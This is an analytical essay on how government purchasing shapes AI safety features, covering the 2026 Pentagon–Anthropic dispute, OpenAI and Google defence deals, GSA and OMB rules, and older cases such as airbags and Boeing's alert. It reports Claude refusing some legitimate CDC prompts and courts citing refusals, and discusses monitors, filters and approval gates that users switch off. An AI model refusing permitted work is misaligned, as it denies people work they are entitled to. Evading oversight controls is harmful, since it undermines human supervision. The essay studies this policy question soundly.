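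Forty agencies using the same vendor's agent under the same contract are closer to one observation than to 40, so the study would need dozens of different products. Staufer and colleagues considered only 95 candidates for their entire index. A single large company could get an answer sooner. It could use administrator settings to randomly assign half of its teams to auto mode and the rest to manual approval, plant the same dangerous commands in both groups, and count how many got through.

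## Safety features in United States government AI contracts in 2026

In 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The department has much more leverage than a city that asks a large software company for a safety feature, because the company can do without the city's business. In 2026 the department used its leverage to demand fewer restrictions from the AI developers.

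### The January memo

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo giving the department's buyers 180 days, until 8 July, to include "any lawful use" language in any contract for AI services. This language lets the department use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's policy forbids it. He also told them to choose models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

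The first instruction concerns contract wording, while the second may also apply to the product itself. Jessica Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University, reads the second in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) as covering technical limits too, such as filters and a model's tendency to refuse certain requests. She concludes that the department doesn't want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful military request because of its developer's safety policy.

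Hegseth gave speed as his justification, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. The two instructions target limits that the supplier sets, and they do not stop the department from supervising AI with its own staff.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in one of the lawsuits that followed, commercial Claude comes with software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov's monitoring software only records a risk score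 for each prompt. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Anthropic also had a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers accept by contract. The department's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not enforce these bans technically or directly see how the department used the model. The dispute was therefore mainly about a contractual promise rather than a product feature.

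In autumn 2025, while they were discussing a new deployment of Claude, the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained by email that the company didn't consider Claude safe for either use. Anthropic thought Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

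Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February. According to an account that the government hasn't disputed, he called their concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

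Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the department, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

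### Who decides what is lawful

The government's main argument is about democracy. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters can't remove a company's executives as they can a president, and those executives could rewrite a usage policy whenever they liked. If every supplier banned different uses, officers would have to keep track of each company's rules as well as the law.

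Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. A commander might then have to wait for the company's permission during an operation. The department also feared that people could die if a model refused a request during active operations.

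Amodei answered that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued in court that a government dissatisfied with the model can choose not to buy it.

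The government is right that a company shouldn't decide what the military may lawfully do. But a company that declines to sell a product for a certain purpose isn't deciding that, because the department can use something else. Anthropic's doubts about reliability resemble a crane maker's load limit, which doesn't give the maker control of the building site. The department still tests each model before approving it and may reach its own view of reliability. Anthropic's objection to surveillance is partly a judgement about what the law ought to say, so the case for leaving that decision to elected officials is stronger.

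Switching to another product is also harder once people depend on the current one. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so much that the administration would use government powers to keep it until it had a replacement. Until the department can switch, a supplier's limit constrains it. This is a much stronger reason to plan for a second supplier than to bar every defence contractor from all dealings with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that the department's AI chief called avoiding dependence on one vendor a priority.

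### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after Hegseth's post. The agreement allows "any lawful use" and deals with surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and department policies. OpenAI says the model will run only in the cloud and that the company keeps control of its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring around the model. It also says it has security-cleared staff "in the loop", which could mean that they approve individual requests or only that they can see how people use the system.

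Google reached a deal with the Pentagon in April. The Information reported that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. The contract reportedly also states that autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States are not proper uses of the system "without appropriate human oversight and control", but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Reuters could not verify the report. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, a source confirmed that the contract permits all lawful use.

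| Developer | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Control over filters once deployed | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Insisted on two outright prohibitions | None, since it can't alter or shut down a deployed Claude Gov | Court record |
| OpenAI | Limits that refer to existing law and department policy | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | The company's statements and contract excerpts |
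| Google | Should not happen "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Google adjusts them at the government's request | A press report |

Anthropic insisted on the firmest written limits but had the least technical control, because it hands the finished model over to the department or a contractor. When a model runs in its developer's cloud, the developer can operate and update a filter in front of it. If OpenAI's description is accurate, its filter could stop a forbidden request before the model answers, whereas Anthropic might never learn that anyone had made such a request. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

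OpenAI's filters may conflict with the "any lawful use" clause in its contract. Tillipman asks which prevails if a filter blocks a lawful request, and the published excerpts don't settle it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped good models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. A filter is weak protection if it lasts only as long as the customer tolerates it, though it still works while it is in place.

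After public criticism, OpenAI added a sentence to its contract on 2 March saying that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman thinks that the word "intentionally" could make the sentence meaningless. If an analyst asks for a summary of foreign phone traffic and the output includes details about 500 Americans, the contract may permit the search because nobody set out to monitor them, even though the result looks much like surveillance.

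The reported wording of Google's contract doesn't specify whether "appropriate" human oversight means that an officer approves each target or that someone watches a screen. Green found the same gap in government policies that call for "meaningful" human involvement. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that neither use should happen without appropriate human oversight.

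Loosening a filter can be reasonable, because filters designed for the general public can block questions that a disease researcher or weapons inspector has good reason to ask. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and its partners until the model was usable for the agency's work. The important questions are which filters the customer can switch off and whether anyone checks what happens afterwards.

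Google also turned down some military work without a comparable penalty. In February it pulled out of a $100 million prize challenge to develop voice control for drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The department evidently objects much more to limits on how it uses a product it already has, which Anthropic wanted, than to a company declining to build something, as Google did.

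A developer that refuses a contract keeps its own product out of a use it considers unsafe, but it may do little to prevent that use, because another supplier can take the work. In 2018, after about 4,000 employees signed a petition, Google let its contract lapse on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme.

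### Why the type of contract matters

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and thinks it is the wrong way to govern surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only its parties, so a limit in OpenAI's agreement doesn't apply to xAI. The parties can also change it without a public debate, as OpenAI did within days. A statute would apply to every supplier and remain in force until Congress changed it.

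Even well-worded safety terms are hard to enforce. The government can end an ordinary contract for convenience or order changes to it. It also interprets what "lawful" means at the moment of use, and a supplier that disagrees may wait months or years for a decision. A supplier with the right to terminate can withdraw its technology, but that doesn't undo a search or strike that has already happened.

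How much a supplier can do depends on how the model reaches the department.

| Route | Rules for disputes | What a developer can do if it objects to a use |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation | The Contract Disputes Act sets out a process | Usually keep performing and claim money later |
| An "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form outside that regulation | Whatever the two sides negotiated | Use only the rights it secured in advance |
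| Another contractor's product | Several contracts, possibly with different terms | Rely on its commercial agreement with that contractor |

Anthropic used two contracting routes. Its $200 million agreement from July 2025 was an "other transaction", and Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's software. OpenAI didn't say which type of agreement it had signed. Outsiders can't tell whether the limits in that agreement are enforceable without knowing its type and seeing the full text.

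Tillipman's argument is convincing for rules about use, since those apply to thousands of later decisions that a supplier can't see. It is less convincing for safety features, because a buyer can check at delivery whether an agent has a stop control and a complete log, and withhold payment if it doesn't. Tillipman herself thinks OpenAI's filters may be the most meaningful protection in its agreement, because they can act in real time. A statute would also need to be enforced, which would be especially hard on classified networks, where few outsiders could detect a violation.

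In April 2026, Axios described Congress as far from passing rules for military AI. Supporters hoped to add some to the annual defence policy bill, which committees planned to work on that summer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because an operator with less time than that may approve decisions without reviewing them. Five seconds is about four times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on each denied claim, but it is still hardly enough to question a target. In October and November, lawyers writing about the Anthropic dispute were still analysing it under existing procurement statutes.

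### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the designation under section 3252, a 2010 defence procurement statute covering the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge stressed that the department remains free to choose its suppliers.

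The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found the department's fears reasonable because Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. The majority did not require bad intent, though the dissenting judge thought that the act did.

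The courts also disagreed about what had provoked the government. The California court blamed Anthropic's criticism, while the appeals court blamed the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the appeals court relied on refusals that Anthropic had since fixed, and on Anthropic's theoretical ability to influence the model through training and updates. This reasoning could apply to any developer, since they all train their models.

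Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) also concludes that a supplier's ordinary training, safety guardrails and limits on use can now count as "manipulation" if they might deny the government a function it needs. A cautious developer could respond by removing guardrails from its government products, though none of these analyses reports that a developer has done so.

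On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the California injunction blocks the broader measures, but The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defence contractors to treat the surviving designation as an active obligation.

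### A clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, tried to write similar demands into civilian contracts. In March it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), meant for all its contracts for AI capabilities. The clause would have licensed the government to use a supplier's system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

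Suppose an agency asked an AI agent to list the home addresses of everyone who had complained about the agency. Under the draft, the supplier would have broken the contract if the agent refused because its developer forbids compiling files on critics, but presumably not if a privacy law required the refusal. The draft thus treated one kind of safety feature, a refusal based on the developer's own judgement, as a defect.

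Suppliers objected to the draft, and GSA rewrote it twice. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* does not mention a ban on refusals, but it is only a summary, and the final clause may still contain some form of the ban. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause replaced detailed rules on political neutrality with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity.

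The final clause requires suppliers to give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". If a system works through intermediate steps, as an agent does, the supplier must provide a summary of the recorded steps, both on screen and in an audit trail that other software can read. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, confirms that the clause covers agentic systems. Suppliers must also give notice of changes to the model, and The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that suppliers may be responsible for this even if another company controls the model.

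These requirements leave suppliers a lot of discretion. A company could argue that a button that stops all of an agency's agents at once is "commercially reasonable", even if the agency wants to stop only one. The audit trail summarises what the system records, so an agent that records little will have a short trail. The clause requires the supplier to make oversight possible, but the agency still has to find people to do it.

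The defence memo and the final GSA clause are fairly compatible. Both reduce the supplier's say over how the government uses AI, and the GSA clause also gives government staff better means of controlling it. A filter operated by the developer might threaten elected authority, but an approval gate operated by an agency does not. A buyer that trusts its own supervision has good reason to want the gate and reject the filter. If that supervision is poor, however, removing the filter takes away the only protection that was working.

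GSA began using the clause before formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026), so it may change again. It applies to new solicitations, and GSA planned to add it to its large catalogue of standing contracts in an update scheduled for 6 November.

### The budget office's rules

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda that put duties on the agencies themselves. M-25-21, which covers the use of AI, sets requirements for "high-impact" systems, those that strongly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight with a way to intervene. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and are supposed to stop using systems that don't comply.

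An agency's chief AI officer can issue a written waiver for a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report waivers to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary of them. It is unclear how many agencies met the April 2026 deadline and how many waivers they have granted. Even a complete count of waivers would be hard to interpret, because an agency with none may have followed every rule or may have classified hardly any of its systems as high-impact.

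M-25-22 covers purchasing and applies to solicitations from about October 2025. It directs agencies to write testing, monitoring and the high-impact practices into their contracts. It also encourages terms that require suppliers to give notice before they add new AI features under an existing contract. Both memoranda exempt national security systems, so they wouldn't apply to the classified uses at the centre of the defence dispute.

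### Whether anything changed in the products

The four-step test requires a buyer's decision, a difference in the deployed product, proof that the decision caused it, and a better outcome. The memo, the emails in the court record and three versions of the GSA clause document the buyer's decisions unusually well. But neither the court record nor the published accounts of the defence agreements shows that any safety setting changed in a deployed system because of the January memo. The contracts are largely unpublished, and the systems run where outsiders can't test them.

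Google must reportedly adjust its filters at the government's request, but this doesn't show that the government has made a request or which filters Google would change. OpenAI's filters may well be running as the company describes, but OpenAI already used filters and would probably have wanted them in any deployment, so its agreement with the government may not be the reason they are there. To determine whether an agreement changed a company's filters, an investigator would need the settings from before and after the agreement and a record of who requested each change.

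The clearest documented difference, which predates the memo, is that Claude Gov's monitor can't block anything, while the commercial product's monitor sometimes can. The court record doesn't show that the department asked for this, and the separation of classified networks from their suppliers might explain it just as well. At the CDC, a customer's problem did lead to a change in a deployed model's behavior. That case comes closest to satisfying the first three steps, though it happened in 2025 and the court record doesn't specify what Anthropic changed.

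Purchasing power had its fastest effect when the government removed a whole product. Within about a week of Trump's order, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had cut off or suspended access to Claude, and one of Anthropic's partners had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The order clearly caused these changes, but nobody has published a comparison of the replacement's safety features with Claude's, so it isn't known whether the switch made the work safer or more dangerous.

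There is no evidence on whether either set of terms leads to better or worse outcomes. Comparing them would require counts of harmful outputs or actions under each, which the department hasn't published. The GSA clause will be easier to study because many of the products it covers are also sold to the public. Anyone with an administrator's account can check whether an agent's audit trail existed before October 2026 and whether it includes the steps the agent took.

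## What purchasing did to safety features in cars, aircraft and software

It may take years to find out whether the contract terms of 2026 changed any AI product. Older purchases have left better records, enough in a few cases to work through all four steps of the test: the buyer's decision, the difference in the product, the cause of that difference and the outcome.

### Government cars and private buyers

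Until 1966 the United States had no general federal safety standards for private cars, but Congress had already set rules for the cars the government bought. *Public Law 88-515* (1964) let federal agencies buy a passenger vehicle only if it had the safety devices that the General Services Administration required, and the agency had to publish its standards. Carmakers could still leave the devices out of other cars, but building two versions of a model is inconvenient, so the rules gave them some reason to fit the devices to every car.

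Two years later Congress ordered safety standards for all new cars. The first had to be based on existing standards and issued by 31 January 1967, and GSA's were an obvious source. The purchasing rules may therefore have affected private buyers mainly by serving as a model for regulation. Regulation also followed so quickly that it is hard to tell what carmakers would have done for private customers if the government had set requirements only for the cars it bought.

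GSA had less leverage than its size suggests. In March 1968 the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that GSA had sought bids on 3,177 sedans and received only one, from American Motors, instead of the usual three or four. For ten years the government had been unable to pay more than $1,500 for a car, while intermediate-size models generally sold to dealers for more than $1,900. A carmaker that expects to lose money on a government order can decline to bid and ignore the safety standards attached to it. An agency that gets an AI tool for $1 may also have little leverage over the vendor.

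In the 1980s the US government used its fleet to promote airbags. The General Services Administration wanted 5,000 1985 model-year cars with driver airbags. General Motors opposed the specification, but Ford was willing to supply its compact Tempo. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, paid to equip the cars and hoped the programme would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to any buyer. According to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), NHTSA had the authority to run such projects as a form of research and to encourage other fleet owners to order airbags.

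The evidence for the government's own cars is good at every step. The government asked for airbags, paid for them and got them. NHTSA later counted 167 crashes in which airbags deployed, across several fleets that included state police cars fitted with airbag kits. It knew of no airbag that had failed to deploy as designed. If it would have heard about every failure, the failure rate was below about 2%, with 95% confidence. Two airbags went off without a crash, but neither hurt anyone.

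It is harder to show that the order brought airbags to private buyers. Ford's technical paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System* describes a system for commercial fleets that used several components from a 1981 experimental programme, so Ford had done part of the work before it adapted the design to the Tempo. By March 1986 Ford was the only American carmaker offering airbags as an option, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). The government bought no airbag cars that year because GSA and Ford couldn't agree on a price, so Ford evidently had some other reason to keep offering them. GSA ordered 1,500 more airbag cars in 1987 for $12 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* reported.

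One likely reason is regulation. On 11 July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to put driver's airbags or automatic seat belts in all vehicles by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Every carmaker had to prepare for that deadline whatever GSA bought. The government fleet may have made airbags an easier choice than automatic belts by showing that they worked on ordinary roads, but nobody knows how many private buyers got one sooner as a result. The 15,000 lives in the title are the government's estimate for all airbags, and the purchase of 6,500 Fords can account for only a small share of them.

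### Matching cities that bought green with cities that didn't

To find out whether a government's purchases change what private customers get, researchers need similar places where the government did not make the purchase. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compared California cities that required their own new buildings to be green with cities that did not. It measured whether private builders in the cities with the requirement became more likely to adopt LEED, a green building standard from the US Green Building Council. The requirement did not apply to private builders.

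A rich city with many new offices may have more green buildings whatever its council does, so comparing all cities that have a policy with all those that don't would be misleading. Matching reduces this problem by comparing each city that has a policy with cities that looked similar before the policy began. Following the same cities over several years also helps, because it keeps a city that always had more green buildings from counting as evidence for the policy.

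Suppose private builders go from two LEED buildings a year to eight in a city with a purchasing policy, and from two to five in its matched cities. Green building grew everywhere, so only three of the six additional buildings would count as an effect of the policy. These numbers are invented, but Simcoe and Toffel did find that cities' purchasing policies led private builders to adopt the standard more.

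The policies also led local suppliers to invest in expertise, according to the summary in NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*. This could plausibly spread the effect, because an architect who learns the standard while designing a city library can offer it to an office developer the next year without charging for the time it took to learn.

Matching can only account for what researchers measure. A council may adopt a green policy because its residents and developers are already becoming keener on green building, in which case private adoption would have risen anyway. The council might also introduce other measures at the same time, such as faster permits for green projects. The estimate could instead be too low because architects work across city boundaries. A policy in one city may increase green building in the city next door, which the study may be using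 for comparison.

LEED is also a building standard rather than a safety feature, and a certificate doesn't prove that a building uses less energy. The study is good evidence for the third step and weaker evidence for the fourth. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to the architect might be a consultant who learns to set up approval gates for a government agency and then does the same for a bank. An agent's developer doesn't need local experts to spread a feature, since it can copy the software to every customer for almost nothing. But the developer can also limit the feature to a government version, while architects could hardly limit what they know about insulation to city buildings.

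### A log that cost extra

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft-hosted email accounts of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and more than 500 individuals. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of government and industry experts called the Cyber Safety Review Board, blames a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft and explains how a customer found the intrusion before Microsoft did.

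The State Department had bought a premium licence, G5. Only premium customers could use the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes. State's security staff used the log to work out which applications normally read the department's email, and wrote a rule that raised an alert when any other application did. On 16 June 2023 the rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal and the rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

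Few, if any, of the other victims had bought this logging. The Commerce Department learned about the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the hackers first got into its data. Microsoft then switched on the premium logs for Commerce, but they covered only later activity because Microsoft had not collected the earlier data. A company that upgrades its plan after an AI agent has done damage could find the same gap in its logs.

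The purchase gave the State Department a safety feature that it would otherwise have lacked, but the benefit came late. A log can't stop anyone from reading a mailbox, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from State alone. However, State's warning started the investigation in which Microsoft identified the other 21 organisations and shut out the stolen key, so the log also helped protect organisations that hadn't paid for it.

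This is a good reason not to leave each customer to decide whether to buy such logs. Suppose a log costs an agency $100,000 and saves it $50,000 on average, but saves other customers $500,000 by exposing attacks on them. The agency would be sensible to refuse it, but customers as a group would be $450,000 worse off.

The licence was also useful only to organisations with people who could analyse the logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board writes that buying the logging alone "would not have been enough", because few organisations analysed this enormous log in detail and smaller ones would find it difficult to do so. State's team had three years of experience with strange mailbox activity, so comparing it with Commerce can't isolate the effect of the licence. A department that pays for better logs may also have better analysts. But without the licence, Commerce had no such log for even excellent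 analysts to examine.

On 19 July 2023, eight days after it first disclosed the intrusion, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that it would add detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of data to its standard audit plan. A Microsoft update that autumn confirmed that the added logs included MailItemsAccessed.

| | Standard plan before | Standard plan after | Premium plan |
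|---|---|---|---|
| MailItemsAccessed log | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time logs are kept by default | 90 days | 180 days | One year |

The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2023) pointed out that Microsoft had not made log data free for all business customers. In February 2024, however, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that every federal agency using Microsoft's audit product would receive the additional logs whatever its licence, and that Microsoft would switch them on automatically.

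It is less certain that purchasing power brought about this change. CISA's director said in July 2023 that the agency had been working with Microsoft for over a year, so the talks began before the intrusion. Security Magazine's *CISA and Microsoft partner to expand access to logging capabilities* (2023) reports that over the past several years CISA's teams had identified critical logs that cost extra. The timing suggests that a public embarrassment quickly achieved what the talks had not. Microsoft may also have worried about losing the goodwill of the federal government, a very large customer, but these accounts don't describe any agency threatening to take its business elsewhere.

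No one has published a count of the intrusions that customers have since caught with the free logs. The log seems worth having, because the Board says the log has exposed other state-backed intrusions into Microsoft's email service. The Board recommended that all cloud companies give customers a basic set of security logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

### An alert that depended on an optional display

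Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The MAX was supposed to have an alert, AOA Disagree, that told pilots when the two sensors gave different readings.

Boeing introduced this alert on the previous generation of the 737 in 2006 because customers had requested it, and installed it on every new aircraft of that generation from then on. This account comes from a passage of the Indonesian accident report quoted in the mailing-list discussion *US House Transportation Committee Preliminary Report into Boeing 737 MAX*. If it is right, some airlines that had never asked for the alert received it because other customers had.

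On the MAX, Boeing again meant the alert to be standard. But the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display of the sensor readings, and more than 80% of the aircraft didn't have a working alert. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how long the problem lasted.

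| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Boeing tested the software and missed the problem |
| August 2017 | Boeing reported the problem to its software supplier, three months after the MAX entered service |
| September 2017 | Boeing decided to postpone the repair until 2020, when it planned to introduce a new version of the MAX |
| August 2018 | Boeing produced a manual for Lion Air that showed a working alert |
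| October 2018 | A Lion Air MAX crashed, and only afterwards did Boeing disclose that the alert didn't work on most aircraft |

Boeing also prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. In a later letter, DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, wrote that Boeing kept building aircraft that violated their approved design. Most airlines therefore received aircraft without the working alert that regulators had approved.

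Boeing argued that the alert is not a safety feature because pilots fly by airspeed, altitude, engine thrust and similar readings, and don't need to compare the angle sensors. This argument has some merit, since the alert could not have switched off MCAS. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the pilots already had a stall warning and disagreeing speed and altitude readings, and one more message might not have told them what to do.

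The alert would probably have been more useful on the aircraft's previous flight, the day before, when the two sensors differed by about 21 degrees throughout. The alert should appear when they differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, so the pilots would very likely have seen it and could have reported it. The Indonesian investigators found that its absence contributed to an engineer's failure to fix the problem before the aircraft flew again. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the accident.

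The House committee's staff likewise call the missing alert one of three missed chances to find the faulty sensor. The workshop that refurbished the sensor and the people who installed it could also have noticed that it was miscalibrated. A working alert might have prevented the crash, but an airline's decision to save money on a display did not cause it.

The alert worked only if the airline had bought the display, but airlines didn't know they were making this choice. The first three steps of the four-step test therefore hold only by accident. Sales figures also don't show how much airlines valued the alert, because most didn't buy the display but all of them thought they were getting the alert.

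AI agents could easily have hidden dependencies of this kind. An alert about unusual behaviour might need a log that comes only with a more expensive plan, and a sales demonstration would probably run on the full product. A buyer can check by triggering each safety feature on the plan it intends to use. The buyer shouldn't rely on the developer's own tests, since Boeing's 2015 test missed the fault.

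### Updates, suppliers and off switches

A government Tempo with an airbag in 1985 still had one in 1988 unless somebody took it out. An AI agent's developer can change its safety features overnight through a remote update. Remote updates helped federal agencies in 2024, when they got Microsoft's additional logs without installing anything. But an update can also remove a feature, and an update to the underlying model can make an unchanged filter less effective. If a buyer tests an agent once a year and the developer updates it every month, the buyer uses 11 of the year's 12 versions without testing them.

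A contract for agents therefore has to cover what happens after delivery. It could require the developer to give notice before weakening a safety feature, and give the buyer the right to repeat its tests and stay on the old version until those tests are finished. Staying on the old version is also risky, because the update may fix a security weakness.

Most agents run on models from three companies, so a safety feature that one of those companies builds for a large customer could reach many products. The buyer might not need every supplier to agree. GSA got its airbags because Ford was willing when General Motors was not. But a buyer that wants fewer restrictions also needs only one willing supplier, as the Defense Department's agreements in 2026 showed.

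When there are few suppliers, it is harder for a buyer to punish one that refuses. Even a city willing to accept the expense of leaving Microsoft may find that the few alternatives also lack the feature it wants. In the 1968 tender, the suppliers could walk away more easily than GSA could. Agencies that buy together have more to offer a supplier, though they also become more dependent on it.

Finally, people can switch off many of an agent's safety features after the purchase. An employee in a hurry wouldn't normally disable a car's airbag, but many Claude Code users turn off permission checks. Sales figures for such features therefore overstate how much they protect people. If 80% of customers buy an agent with an approval gate and keep the gate on for half of their agents' work, the gate covers 40% of all customers' agent work, assuming that all customers use their agents equally.

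An administrator can prevent some of this by locking the setting, if the product allows it. If staff need to be able to turn an approval gate off, the agent's log should record who did so, when and for how long. Without that record, a gate that someone turned off for an afternoon and then turned back on will look normal to an investigator, whereas anyone who inspects a car after a crash can see that an airbag is missing.
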